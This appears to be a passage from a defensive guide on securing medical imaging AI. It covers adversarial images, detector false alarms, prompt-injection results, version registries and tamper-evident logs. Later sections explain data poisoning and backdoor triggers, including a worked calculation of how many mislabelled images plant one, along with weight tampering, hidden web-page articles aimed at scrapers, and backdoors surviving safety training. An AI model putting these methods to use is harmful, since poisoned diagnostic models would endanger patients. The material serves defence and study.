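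The first dataset had single-lead traces with four possible labels. Projected gradient descent at an ε of 50 (measured on the trace's scale, so not comparable with the values for images) cut the new group's accuracy from 85.6% to 5.6%. An ordinary group did about as badly, at 2.8%. But averaged over all alert thresholds, the new group marked 68% of its wrong answers as uncertain, and the ordinary group only 16%. Out of 100 altered traces, the new group would therefore give about 30 wrong answers without an alert, and the ordinary group about 82.

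The benefit was much smaller against a weaker attack, with an ε of 10. The new group made more mistakes than the ordinary one but marked more of them as uncertain, leaving about 24 unmarked errors per 100 traces instead of 28.

On the second dataset, 12-lead traces with nine labels, the new group marked 65% of its errors at an ε of 0.05, compared with 27% for the ordinary group. Both groups were 80.3% accurate on unaltered traces. Adversarial training reduced that accuracy to 58.4%.

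Wiedeman and Wang also simulated a clinic in which the software passed its least certain cases to doctors. The new group left the fewest errors on the 12-lead traces when some were altered. The simulation assumed that the doctors were always right and that half of the traces had been altered, far more than any hospital is likely to see.

### A thousand false alarms for ten altered images

Suppose a hospital processes 100,000 studies a year, and someone has altered 10 of them. Its detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of altered studies, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it passes 99% of unaltered ones.

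The detector flags 9 or 10 of the altered studies. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 unaltered ones, or about 1,000, so fewer than 1% of the studies it flags are altered. The table shows how this percentage changes with specificity if sensitivity stays at 95%.

| Specificity | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 9% |
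| 99.99% | 10 | 49% |

The noise detector's false-alarm rate of 3.0% puts it in the first row, with about eight false alarms a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 500 hours a year, compared with about 170 hours at 99% specificity. Staff who see hundreds of false alarms for every real one will probably stop investigating alarms properly.

A hospital can reduce alarms by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss more attacks. If specificity rose to 99.9% and sensitivity fell to 70%, staff would see about 107 alarms a year, 7 of them real, and would miss 3 altered studies. This would be a better setting for most hospitals, because staff might actually follow up two alarms a week.

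Small tests can't show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough. If it raised no false alarms on 624 X-rays, the true rate could still be almost 0.5%, or nearly 500 false alarms a year. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 unaltered studies without a false alarm. A large hospital can reach that number by running the detector on its own images for a few months, without acting on the alarms, and can then set the threshold from the results.

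If the hospital stores a hash of each file at capture, software can also start the investigation by checking the flagged file against that hash. A mismatch justifies calling the security team at once.

The same detector is far more useful where altered images are common. If an insurer receives 1,000 photographs from a clinic it already suspects, and 100 are altered, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity raises 95 true alarms and 9 false ones.

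### Can clinicians spot an altered image?

If an altered image fools only the software, a radiologist can still make the right diagnosis but may not detect the attack. The only clue is that the software disagrees with the radiologist, and software often does so because of ordinary mistakes.

The breast-cancer model studied by Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* missed 30 of 74 cancers on unaltered mammograms. A radiologist who noticed another miss would therefore have little reason to suspect an attack.

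Zhou and colleagues mainly studied alterations that change what the radiologist sees. They trained networks to add or remove signs of cancer in mammograms, and the model then misclassified 69.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Five breast-imaging radiologists judged whether each mammogram in an equal mix of real and altered images was real. After studying 100 mammograms, each shown before and after alteration, they repeated the task with new images.

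| Reader's experience | Altered images recognised, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, then 30% | 94%, then 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, then 65% | 65%, then 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, then 51% | 100%, then 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, then 70% | 94%, then 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44%, then 27% | 61%, then 65% |

Training clearly helped only the reader with 12 years' experience. The reader with 13 years recognised more altered images but also rejected half of the real ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest the extra false alarms would be tolerable, but this seems doubtful when altered images are rare. Even the best reader rejected about 5% of real images, which would mean about 5,000 false alarms in 100,000 studies.

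The readers had no patient histories or earlier scans, and they weren't asked to make a diagnosis. Their results therefore don't show exactly how they would perform at work, where they would have more information but no warning that an image might be false.

Newer studies have tested entirely artificial X-rays, a slightly different problem. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes one in which radiologists judged chest X-rays from RoentGen, a specialised image generator, with 62% to 78% accuracy. RSNA reports that years of experience made no difference. Only 41% of the 17 radiologists suspected that any images were artificial before the researchers told them, according to Particle.news' *Deepfake X-Rays Can Fool Radiologists and AI, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

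Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested whether four radiologists could recognise X-rays made with two general-purpose image generators from OpenAI and Google. The radiologists recognised 56.1% of the X-rays generated from a written description alone, but only 34.0% when the generator also had a real, healthy X-ray to work from. They mistook 7.6% of genuine X-rays for artificial ones. An attacker using these newer tools needs only a description and an ordinary X-ray, and does not have to train networks as the team that altered the mammograms did.

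Clinicians may also look less carefully once they have seen the software's answer. If it has marked a chest X-ray as normal, a busy radiologist may spend less time searching for the thin line of a pneumothorax. None of these reader studies measured this effect, but it would undermine the argument that a doctor will catch the software's mistakes. A hospital could reduce the risk by having radiologists record their own finding before they see the software's result, though this would reduce any time the software saves.

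### Checking for hidden instructions

Prompt injection needs different checks, because an injected sentence can look like anything a clinician might write.

*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) gives an example in which a note citing expert consensus changes the recommendation for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive medicine to reassurance. The note gives the model no command that a filter could search for.

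The researchers tested single models and teams of AI agents, in which several copies of a model discuss a case before answering. They added one misleading passage to each of 591 medical exam questions, using eight kinds of attack. The table shows how often a correct answer changed to the wrong answer the attacker wanted. MDAgents is one of the agent systems, and Qwen and Llama are the underlying models.

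| Defence | Single model, Qwen | MDAgents, Qwen | MDAgents, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 20.1% | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Repeating the task after the record | 23.6% | 25.7% | 55.5% |
| PromptGuard 2, which flags suspicious records | 18.3% | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspicious text | 14.3% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Checking judgements against findings | 4.1% | 3.7% | 7.4% |

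Discussion among agents gave little protection because they all read the same injected text. In the Llama teams, most agents agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two-thirds with one. Groups of image models have the same weakness.

The last row is the researchers' own defence. It grew out of an odd result: when they asked a model that had followed an injected statement to compare that statement with the patient's findings, it rejected the statement 84% to 89% of the time. Their software works after the system has given its first answer:

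1. It separates the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. It checks whether any judgement supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, it compares every judgement with the findings and removes those that the findings don't support.
4. If it has removed anything, the system answers again from the remaining record.

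Accuracy on records without an attack stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of the undefended systems. By comparison, MDAgents' accuracy without an attack fell from 81.4% to 61.9% with a version of Llama trained to resist injection.

Sakib and colleagues report that their defence also works against attackers who know about it. However, it relies on the findings as evidence, so an invented blood test result should be harder to catch than an invented opinion. The defence was also less effective when models wrote free-text recommendations, where the share of harmful answers fell from 26–33% to 12–20%, depending on the system. The remaining risk is worrying because free-text recommendations are closer to report writing than exam answers are.

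One defence against instructions hidden in images uses text-recognition software to extract any writing, gives it to the model separately, and then repeats the user's request. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested this defence on three models with non-medical images, and attacks still succeeded 21%, 6% and 5% of the time. The attackers had prepared their images for undefended models, so attacks designed to get around the defence might succeed more often.

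Medical images could suit this approach because they normally contain only a few kinds of text, such as a side marker, a name or a measurement. Software could flag any text that reads like a sentence. The software would have to recognise faint lettering at least as well as the diagnostic model does, since low-contrast instructions still worked against some models in the cancer study.

Strict checks can also block legitimate work. In *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2025) call this over-defence. Their method shows the model artificial examples of clinical requests to help it refuse harmful ones, such as a request to use a CT scan for insurance fraud. They found giving the model more examples reduced wrongful refusals of ordinary clinical questions.

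### What to do with a flagged study

When a check raises an alert, the system should withhold the AI result, whether positive or negative, and send the study for ordinary reading. The patient then gets the care they would have had without the software, so a false alarm does little harm. A flagged X-ray should keep its normal place in the queue. Otherwise, someone could delay a patient's diagnosis by triggering the detector.

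The screen also has to show what happened, because staff may mistake a missing result for a normal one. A message such as "AI result withheld: image failed an input check. Read as usual" would be enough for most alerts. It shouldn't describe the scan as fake, since most alerts will be false, and a similar warning made radiologists in the CT tampering study doubt genuine findings.

If the hash doesn't match or the radiologist thinks someone has changed the anatomy in the image, the hospital should retrieve the original from the scanner and compare it with the patient's earlier scans. If the original is gone, the hospital should repeat the scan.

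## Recording which model version produced each result

To find out why a result was wrong, staff need to know which model version produced it, but the product name and number on the screen rarely identify the exact version.

### The parts of a version

A useful record fixes all the parts of a version together. The last two rows of this table apply only to language models.

| Part | How it can change under the same name |
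|---|---|
| Weights | The manufacturer retrains or compresses the model |
| Preprocessing code | A programmer changes how the software crops or shrinks images |
| Thresholds | Someone raises the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Software libraries | A new release resizes images in a slightly different way |
| Container image | The manufacturer rebuilds it on an updated base |
| Hardware-dependent settings | A new graphics processor or driver does the arithmetic in another order |
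| Prompt | An engineer rewords one sentence of the standing instructions |
| Supplier's model identifier | The supplier uses the same name for a newer model |

A container image packages a model's code with the libraries and settings it needs, so that the model runs in much the same way on different machines. Developers usually build it on a base image from another organisation. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a patch to a base image changes every system that inherits from it. They also found that 48 typical open-source AI projects together depend on 11,508 packages. One diagnostic product would need far fewer, but still too many to list by hand, so keeping the whole container image is the practical way to preserve the exact versions used.

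Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which saves memory and time. The smaller model often keeps its old name, so the change is easy to overlook. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that the smaller model can be less accurate on cases near a decision boundary.

Hardware matters because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders. The difference is usually harmless, but an X-ray that scores 0.50001 on one machine could score 0.49999 on another and fall below a cutoff of 0.5.

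The parts also have to match one another. For example, developers often adapt a large language model by training a small add-on file called an adapter, which works properly only with the exact model they trained it on. With a different model, the software may still run and give plausible answers, so nobody notices the mismatch.

### Why a version number is not enough

A version number is a label that somebody chooses, and a developer can forget to change it. A hospital that edits its own cutoff will probably never think to update the number. Container image labels have the same weakness, because a developer can attach "4.1" to one image today and to another next month.

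A hash is more reliable than a version label because it depends only on the file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 64 characters whether the file is a one-line settings file or several gigabytes of weights. The chance that two different files share a hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Anyone with the file can therefore check which version it is without trusting the label.

One hash can cover a whole version:

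V = H(list of h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

- h₁ to hₙ are the hashes of the separate parts, such as the weights, the settings file and the container image.
- The list also includes, as plain text, anything that isn't a file, such as the type of graphics processor.
- H is the hash function, and V is the hash of the finished list.

If someone changes the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.60, the hash of the settings file changes, which changes the list and therefore V. Programmers already use a similar list, called a lockfile, to keep library versions fixed in ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems need one that also covers the models, prompts and data.

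A hash shows whether two files are identical, but not whether a difference matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in a code comment changes the file's hash without changing any diagnosis. Staff still need ordinary version numbers to talk about releases, and can use the hash to check that they mean the same one.

A hash also doesn't show how a file was made. A model with a backdoor still has a valid hash, so manufacturers also need signatures and component lists. Nobody can check a weights file by repeating the training, because small differences in timing and rounding build up until two runs produce different weights. For the same reason, nobody can recreate the file from the training data if every copy is lost, so the manufacturer or hospital has to keep the file itself as well as its hash.

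### What goes into a registry entry

The model registry holds one entry for each version. An entry for a chest X-ray model might look like this. The details are invented.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Name and number | Chest X-ray model 4.1.2 | Lets people refer to the version |
| Version hash | 7c1e… | Connects the entry to the logs |
| Weights | Storage location and hash | Lets staff retrieve and check the exact file |
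| Preprocessing and settings | Hash of the code, cutoff of 0.50 | Explains how an image became a score and a label |
| Container image | Storage location and hash | Fixes the libraries |
| Hardware | Processor, driver and numerical precision | Helps explain small differences in scores |
| Intended use | Adults, frontal X-rays | Shows whether a case was suitable for the model |
| Test results | Accuracy, robust accuracy, test data and attack settings | Shows what the tests covered |
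| Approval | Name, date and device identifier | Shows who accepted the version |
| Places of use | Emergency department, 12 January to 20 June | Shows where and when it ran |
| Previous version | 4.1.1 | Identifies a candidate for rollback |

For a language model, the entry must also include the full prompt, the supplier's model identifier, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the answers vary.

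Staff should not edit an entry after approval, except to add the dates and places of use. A changed cutoff needs a new entry, because editing the existing one would make every earlier result appear to have used the new cutoff.

### What to log for each result

The registry describes versions, while the inference log records each time a model runs. For each image, the log needs:

- the time, the study's identifier, and whether the run started automatically or by hand
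- the version hash and the name of the server
- a hash of the pixels that the model received
- the score, the cutoff and the label that the doctor saw
- the reason for any failure
- what the doctor did with the result, if the system can record it.

The hash should cover the pixels separately from the rest of the file, because an archive may correct a misspelled name in the header or compress the file without losing any detail, and either change would give the whole file a new hash. If the archive keeps the original image, the log doesn't need a second copy. At about two kilobytes per entry, logging 100,000 studies a year would take only 200 megabytes.

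The model's score matters as much as its label, because if the log contains only "negative", an investigator can't tell whether the X-ray scored just below the cutoff or far below it.

For language models, the log should also identify the prompt, the answer filters, and any collection of documents the model searches. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a system whose answers got worse over two weeks in which its operators changed its document index, a filter and the prompt. Response times and error rates looked normal. If each log entry had included the versions of all three, the operators could have compared answers from before and after each change.

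Someone who wants to hide an attack may edit the log. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a log that makes such edits visible, designed for software that coordinates tasks such as discharging patients. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Each log entry stores the hash of the entry before it, so if an intruder changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. To hide the change, the intruder would have to rewrite every later entry too. Wu and colleagues also have the software sign each entry, but they acknowledge that someone with enough access could still delete the latest entries. A hospital can reduce this risk by regularly copying the latest hash to a system with different administrators. Wu and colleagues have tried their design only on past records.

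### PACS-AI, a registry in use

PACS-AI is a free, open-source platform that collects studies from a hospital's archive, runs AI models on them and shows the results to doctors. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes its installation at six Canadian hospitals, although two of the six sites are the University of Alberta and the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal. The Montreal and Ottawa heart institutes run heart models on new patients, while the other four sites mainly use the platform to analyse past cases. A throat-cancer model also entered observational use with new patients in July 2026.

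Each model comes with a manifest, a file that specifies the scan type, which studies are eligible, the container image, and the input and output formats. The platform pins each run to an exact version, so the model doesn't update automatically. The platform's run history records that version with the start time, duration and outcome.

Every model also needs a model facts label before doctors can see its results. The label summarises:

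- the intended use and the patients for whom the model is suitable
- its performance, overall and for different groups of patients
- the ways in which it is known to fail
- its calibration, which is how closely its predicted probabilities match what happens
- the date when someone last revalidated it.

The labels have versions too, so a doctor who looks up an old result can in principle see the label as it was at the time.

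Kadoury and colleagues report figures for the Montreal Heart Institute, where three models analyze coronary angiograms, X-ray films of the arteries that supply the heart. Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the platform created 607 jobs from 413 studies, one for each model it tried to run on a study. It completed 515 (84.8%). It rejected the other 92 before any model ran because the retrieved study contained no images of the kind the models needed.

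The 84.8% therefore measures how well studies reached the models, not diagnostic accuracy. The result is still useful for record-keeping because the platform displayed a reason for each failure instead of leaving a blank.

Doctors' ratings are also attached to the model version. Over 13 weeks, doctors in Montreal rated 638 results, 14.9% of those returned, and 78.1% of the ratings were positive. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 were for a missed finding and 19 for using the wrong images or the wrong side of the body. Retraining the model probably wouldn't fix the second problem if the platform had sent it the wrong images. The ratings can't be used to estimate accuracy, because doctors reviewed flagged results and disagreements more often than ordinary ones.

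Kadoury and colleagues also audited the registry and the code for every model. They could not build clean copies of the heart-ultrasound software because files were missing, including the component that identifies the view in each recording. One model facts label listed the wrong type of scan, and the weights files for several models were missing. None of these models had reached clinical display, so the defects harmed no patients. But the developers of PACS-AI care about version control more than most, and their registry had entries that nobody could have used to run the model. Other hospitals can expect similar gaps, which they can look for by regularly rebuilding each registered version from its stored files and running it on a test image.

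Kadoury and colleagues found that the same model performed differently with different libraries from PyTorch, a widely used set of tools for building and running neural networks. Some of the libraries processed images differently. The team doesn't report how large the differences were or which releases caused them. They now send ten benchmark exams with each container so that every site can check that the model's predictions match those its developers got.

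Ten exams may be too few if the hospital compares only the model's labels. If a fault changes the label on a share q of exams, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen exams will reveal it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Ten exams have a 40% chance of revealing a fault that affects 5% of exams, but only a 10% chance of revealing one that affects 1%. The hospital would need about 300 exams for a 95% chance of revealing the rarer fault.

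Comparing scores works much better than comparing labels. A change in how the software shrinks images will alter almost every score slightly, so even ten exams should reveal it. The hospital has to allow for tiny differences in scores between graphics processors, perhaps by accepting scores within 0.001 of the original. Including exams that score close to the cutoff would also help, because their labels are the first to change.

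### Sending the version with the result

The log and registry stay in the hospital, but another hospital may receive the AI result with the patient's images. The result should therefore carry its own version information. DICOM has several places for it:

| Type of result | Field | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Structured report | Algorithm Name and Algorithm Version | Yes, within the algorithm template |
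| Outline of an organ or lesion | Segment Algorithm Name (0062,0009) | Yes, unless a person drew the outline |
| Outline of an organ or lesion | Algorithm Version (0066,0031) | Only if the product includes an optional group of fields |
| Any of these | Software Versions (0018,1020) | Yes for outlines, but not for every other type of result |
| Any of these | Unique Device Identifier (0018,1009) | Only if the product includes an optional group of fields |

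A structured report stores findings as labelled items that software can search. DICOM's *TID 4019 Algorithm Identification* (2026), the template for identifying the algorithm in such a report, requires the algorithm's name and version and has optional fields for its manufacturer and parameters. The rules are looser for outlines. DICOM's *Segmentation Image Module* (2026) lets a product name the algorithm that drew a tumour's outline without giving the algorithm's version, although the product must still fill in the more general Software Versions field. The module also has an optional group of fields for identifying the algorithm, and if a product includes that group, DICOM's *Algorithm Identification Macro* (2024) requires the version.

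DICOM leaves the choice of version identifier to the manufacturer, so even a required version field may contain only "4.1". According to DICOM's *Common Equipment IE Modules* (2024), the Software Versions field can list the libraries and configuration files that significantly affect a result, so it would be a sensible place for the version hash. DICOM's release notes for the 10 June edition (2026) list no change to how results identify their algorithms.

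PACS-AI saves the results of two of its heart models as a secondary capture, which is essentially a screenshot. If the model version appears only in that image, a doctor can read it, but a program searching the archive's DICOM fields won't find it.

A unique device identifier (UDI) is a code for a medical device on the market. It combines a device identifier with a production identifier, according to DICOM's *UDI Macro* (2024). The UDI helps staff match a result to a recall notice, but it can't replace the version hash because it doesn't change when a hospital edits its own cutoff.

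Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an international organisation, writes profiles, which are detailed instructions for using standards such as DICOM so that products from different companies work together. Three of them concern AI in radiology:

- AI Results covers how products store, send and display AI findings. IHE's *AI Results* bases the storage on DICOM, so products that follow it can use the version fields above.
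- AI Result Assessment covers how doctors' ratings of individual results are recorded and shared.
- AI Workflow for Imaging covers how systems request and manage AI processing.

*IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) combines all three in one reporting workflow. However, IHE's *Radiology (RAD) Domain* page still lists them as trial versions, and the workflow profile dates from 2020. IHE's working notes show that 13 companies tested AI Results between 2022 and 2025. The committee had considered finalising it in 2025 but did not.

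Electronic health records are further behind. HL7's *DICOM SR to FHIR Resource Mapping IG* (2023) describes how to copy the algorithm's identity from a structured report into FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, but HL7 marks the guide as an unofficial draft.

So a vendor's claim to support these standards doesn't guarantee that its results include a usable model version. Before buying a product, a hospital can ask for a sample result file and check what the version fields contain.

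### An invented case, six months later

On 3 April, a man comes to the emergency department with chest pain, and the AI software labels his X-ray negative for pneumothorax. On 5 October, a radiologist opens the old X-ray to compare it with a new one, sees a small pneumothorax at the top of the left lung, and asks why the software missed it. The hospital has updated the software twice since April.

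1. The investigator opens the structured report stored with the X-ray. It gives the version as 4.1.2 and the time as 02:14.
2. The log entry for that time contains the version hash, 7c1e…, and a hash of the pixels. The score was 0.47 and the cutoff was 0.50.
3. The investigator retrieves the X-ray from the archive and recalculates the pixel hash. It matches both the log and the hash that the scanner stored at capture, so nobody altered the image in between.
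4. The registry entry for 7c1e… leads to the weights, settings and container image. Their hashes match as well.
5. The investigator starts the old version on the same type of graphics processor and runs the ten benchmark exams. The scores agree with the recorded ones.
6. The old version gives the X-ray a score of 0.47 again. The current version gives it 0.66.

The old version most likely made an ordinary error that the update happened to correct. The conclusion would have been different if the log had shown a score of 0.62 and a cutoff of 0.70, while the registry listed the approved cutoff as 0.50. In that case, the model would have found the pneumothorax but a changed setting would have hidden it, and the hospital would have had to find every other patient affected.

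Losing any one of the records would have weakened the investigation or stopped it:

| Missing record | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Version in the stored result | The investigator depends entirely on the log, and another hospital has nothing to go on |
| Log entry | There is no original score to compare with the repeated one |
| Hash of the pixels | The X-ray may have changed since the model read it |
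| Original X-ray | There is nothing to run the model on |
| Registry entry | The version hash leads nowhere |
| Weights file | Nobody can recreate it by retraining |
| Settings | The score may match, but the reason for the label is uncertain |
| Container image | A new installation may use different libraries and give another score |
| Hardware details | A small difference in the score has no clear explanation |
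| Benchmark results | A mistake in rebuilding the old version may go unnoticed |

The absent weights files that Kadoury and colleagues found in their own registry would have ended this investigation at step 4.

Hospitals also have to coordinate how long they keep each item. A log that lasts ten years is of limited use if the manufacturer deletes old weights after two. Because logs contain patient information, a hospital can't keep everything forever. PACS-AI sites set explicit schedules for keeping and destroying data, and these schedules could cover the model files too.

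### Models that run on a supplier's computers

Step 4 is impossible if an outside supplier hosts the model, because the hospital never receives the weights. For example, a hospital might send radiology reports to a supplier's language model to be summarized. The hospital can hash its own prompt and software, but for the model it can record only the identifier the supplier provides.

Some model identifiers refer to whichever release the supplier currently recommends, so the model behind them can change from one day to the next. Others refer to one dated release. A hospital should pin its software to a dated release where it can, but it still has to trust the supplier not to change what runs under that name. The supplier may also adjust its filters or compress the model to save money.

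Such changes can be large. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an old case in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. They point out that customers adjust their prompts, thresholds and filters to suit one model, then test them together with the model. If the supplier replaces the model, customers can restore their own parts but not the combination they tested.

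A similar problem arises when the supplier retires a model, even with plenty of notice, because the hospital can no longer run that model to investigate a result.

A contract can help with some of this. The terms below are examples of what a hospital or device manufacturer could ask for.

| Contract term | What it secures | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A dated identifier in every response | A record of which model the supplier says it used | Whether that model really ran |
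| Notice before any change | Time to test the replacement | Urgent security fixes, which may come sooner |
| A period with both models available | A comparison on the same cases | Any case that comes up after the period ends |
| Storage of retired models, with reruns on request | Investigation of old results | Access if the supplier closes or no longer has suitable hardware |
| A signed hash of the model in use | Evidence in a later dispute | Whether the supplier hashed the model that it actually ran |

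The last term is closest to what Cesarano and Monperrus recommend, a negotiated contract tied to cryptographic snapshots of the model. They argue that a customer can enforce a pinned version only by keeping a local copy or relying on a neutral registry whose past records can't be changed. Customers usually have neither option for a supplier's private model.

A hospital can check for unannounced changes by sending the model the same test cases every day. With 100 questions, a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51% would be obvious. A fall from 84% to 80% could easily be chance, since a language model may answer the same question differently on different days. The test also covers only the tasks in the question set, so it could miss a model getting worse at describing fractures if all the questions were about pneumonia.

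The alternative is to run a model with public weights on the hospital's own computers. PACS-AI can do this with MedGemma 1.5, a Google model that drafts chest X-ray reports. The hospital can hash the weight files, store them and run them again years later. But it has to provide the hardware and maintenance. Kadoury and colleagues also describe their MedGemma installation as a technical demonstration, not a model ready for clinical use.

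For diagnosis, being able to reproduce old results is a good reason to prefer a local model, even if a hosted one is somewhat more accurate. For lower-risk work such as drafting appointment letters, a hosted model may be acceptable. In either case, the hospital should save every prompt and answer in full. With a hosted model, it may have no other way to find out later what the model wrote.

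## Protecting training data and model files from tampering

A hospital's version record can be accurate even if someone tampered with the model before the hospital received it. An update gives an attacker several chances to tamper with the model, because the manufacturer adds new training records, may build on another organisation's model, and then sends a new file to every hospital that uses the product.

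### How tampering gets into an update

Suppose a manufacturer retrains its chest X-ray model on a million images from 50 hospitals. A technician at one hospital could submit X-rays that show a pneumothorax but are labeled "healthy". With enough of these poisoned records, the next version will miss more pneumothoraces at every hospital.

The technician could plant a backdoor by adding a small mark, such as a bright square in one corner, to each mislabelled X-ray. The model would then answer "healthy" whenever the mark appears. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor because none of the test images has the mark.

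Many developers fine-tune another organisation's pretrained model, which may already contain a backdoor. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors survived the main kinds of safety training for language models.

An attacker who can replace the finished weights file doesn't need the training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false biomedical facts into a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights, and the model performed about as well as before on other biomedical tasks. Some model files can also run programs. Cesarano and Monperrus describe about 100 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, that ran malicious code on any computer that loaded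 them.

### How many poisoned records are enough?

Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, argues that 100 to 500 poisoned records can plant a backdoor, however large the training set is. The analysis draws on 41 security studies and adds eight hypothetical attacks on health care. It includes no new experiments, so readers need to check whether each claim comes from the studies or from the hypothetical attacks.

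| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 100 to 500 poisoned records can plant a backdoor that works at least 60% of the time | Other teams' laboratory experiments, many on everyday images and general text |
| 250 to 300 poisoned X-rays among a million could make a model miss pneumonia in one group of patients | Imagined scenario, medium confidence |
| 200 to 500 paid "patients" could give doctors false histories that later become training data | Imagined scenario, low confidence |
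| Hospitals would often take 6 to 12 months to notice poisoning, and sometimes years | Expert judgement |
| Privacy rules make poisoning harder to trace | Abtahi's own reading of US and European law |
| Disagreement between several models could reveal poisoning | Abtahi's own proposal, not yet tested in hospitals |

Five of the eight scenarios have a medium confidence rating, which means that studies in related fields support them, and the other three have a low rating.

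Some of the borrowed figures are also hard to trace. Abtahi gives a success rate of 65% to 85% for vision transformers, but the study cited beside it dates from 2018, two years before researchers introduced vision transformers. The figure may come from one of the other studies listed in an appendix.

The central claim is still plausible, and a simple model helps to explain it:

logit = s + v·t

- s is the part of the logit that comes from the ordinary image.
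- t is 1 if the attacker's mark is present and 0 if it isn't.
- v is the weight that the model gives to the mark, which starts at 0.

After each image, training changes v by −η(p − y)t. Here η is the learning rate, which scales each change, and p is the predicted probability of a pneumothorax. The label y is 1 for "pneumothorax" and 0 for "healthy". If the image has no mark, t is 0, so v stays the same.

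If η is 0.01 and s stays at 1.5, the logit of the X-ray that scored 0.82, v reaches −1.5 after about 230 marked images labeled "healthy". The same X-ray with the mark then scores only 0.50. Training usually goes through the data several times, so 46 poisoned images seen five times each would be enough. The number of clean images makes no difference, because they don't have the mark and training on them can't make the model ignore it.

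An attacker needs more poisoned images if clean images also contain the trigger. In Abtahi's pneumonia scenario, the trigger is a group of patients, and the training set should include many correctly labelled X-rays from that group. If 10,000 of those show pneumonia, 250 mislabelled ones would make up only 2.4% of the group's pneumonia X-rays, and the model would still learn to recognise pneumonia in these patients. The attacker would need thousands of poisoned records or a much rarer trigger, so the scenario seems weaker than its medium rating suggests.

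The fine-tuning experiments by Yang and colleagues fit this explanation. Their poisoned models gave harmful advice on ordinary patient notes with no special mark, so clean examples directly contradicted the poisoned ones. Harmful answers became more common as the share of poisoned examples rose, and recommendations for unnecessary CT scans and X-rays levelled off only when that share reached about 75%.

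### False medical articles in a language model's training text

In January 2025, *Nature Medicine* published an experiment by Alber and colleagues on the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.001% of the text, with 2,000 articles of false claims about vaccines, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Harmful content in the resulting model's output rose by 4.8%.

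The increase is modest, but the attack would take very little effort. The team used AI to generate 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours. At that rate, 2,000 articles take about 20 minutes. The 0.001% is a share of the whole Pile, most of which is about other things, so the attackers changed a larger share of the training text about vaccines.

Standard medical tests did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones. NYU Langone, where members of the team work, also describes how an attacker could hide false articles in the invisible code of a web page, timed for when a data collector is due to copy the page. No reviewer would see the articles before they entered the training text.

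The team's defence checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score of 85.7% for the defence. This score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. The two figures imply that about one alarm in five was false. The defence checks the model's output, so it does not repair the poisoned model.

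For a hospital already running a language model that retrieves documents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* rates hidden instructions in web pages or clinical notes as often more pressing than poisoning.

### Versioned datasets with recorded sources

A versioned dataset works like a model registry for training records. Each time the data change, software such as DVC or lakeFS saves a snapshot that nobody can alter afterwards, and every training run names the snapshot it used. For each X-ray, the record should give:

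- a hash of the image and its label
- the hospital, the scanner and the date
- the account that submitted it
- who labelled it, under which instructions, and who approved it.

Goh and colleagues want developers who train on patient notes to record the source systems and the period the notes cover. The manufacturer has to record this during training. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that training isn't exactly repeatable, so nobody can reconstruct the training history later from the finished model.

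A snapshot proves which records the manufacturer used and which account submitted them, but not that the labels are right. An insider with permission to submit X-rays can produce a false record that is properly documented.

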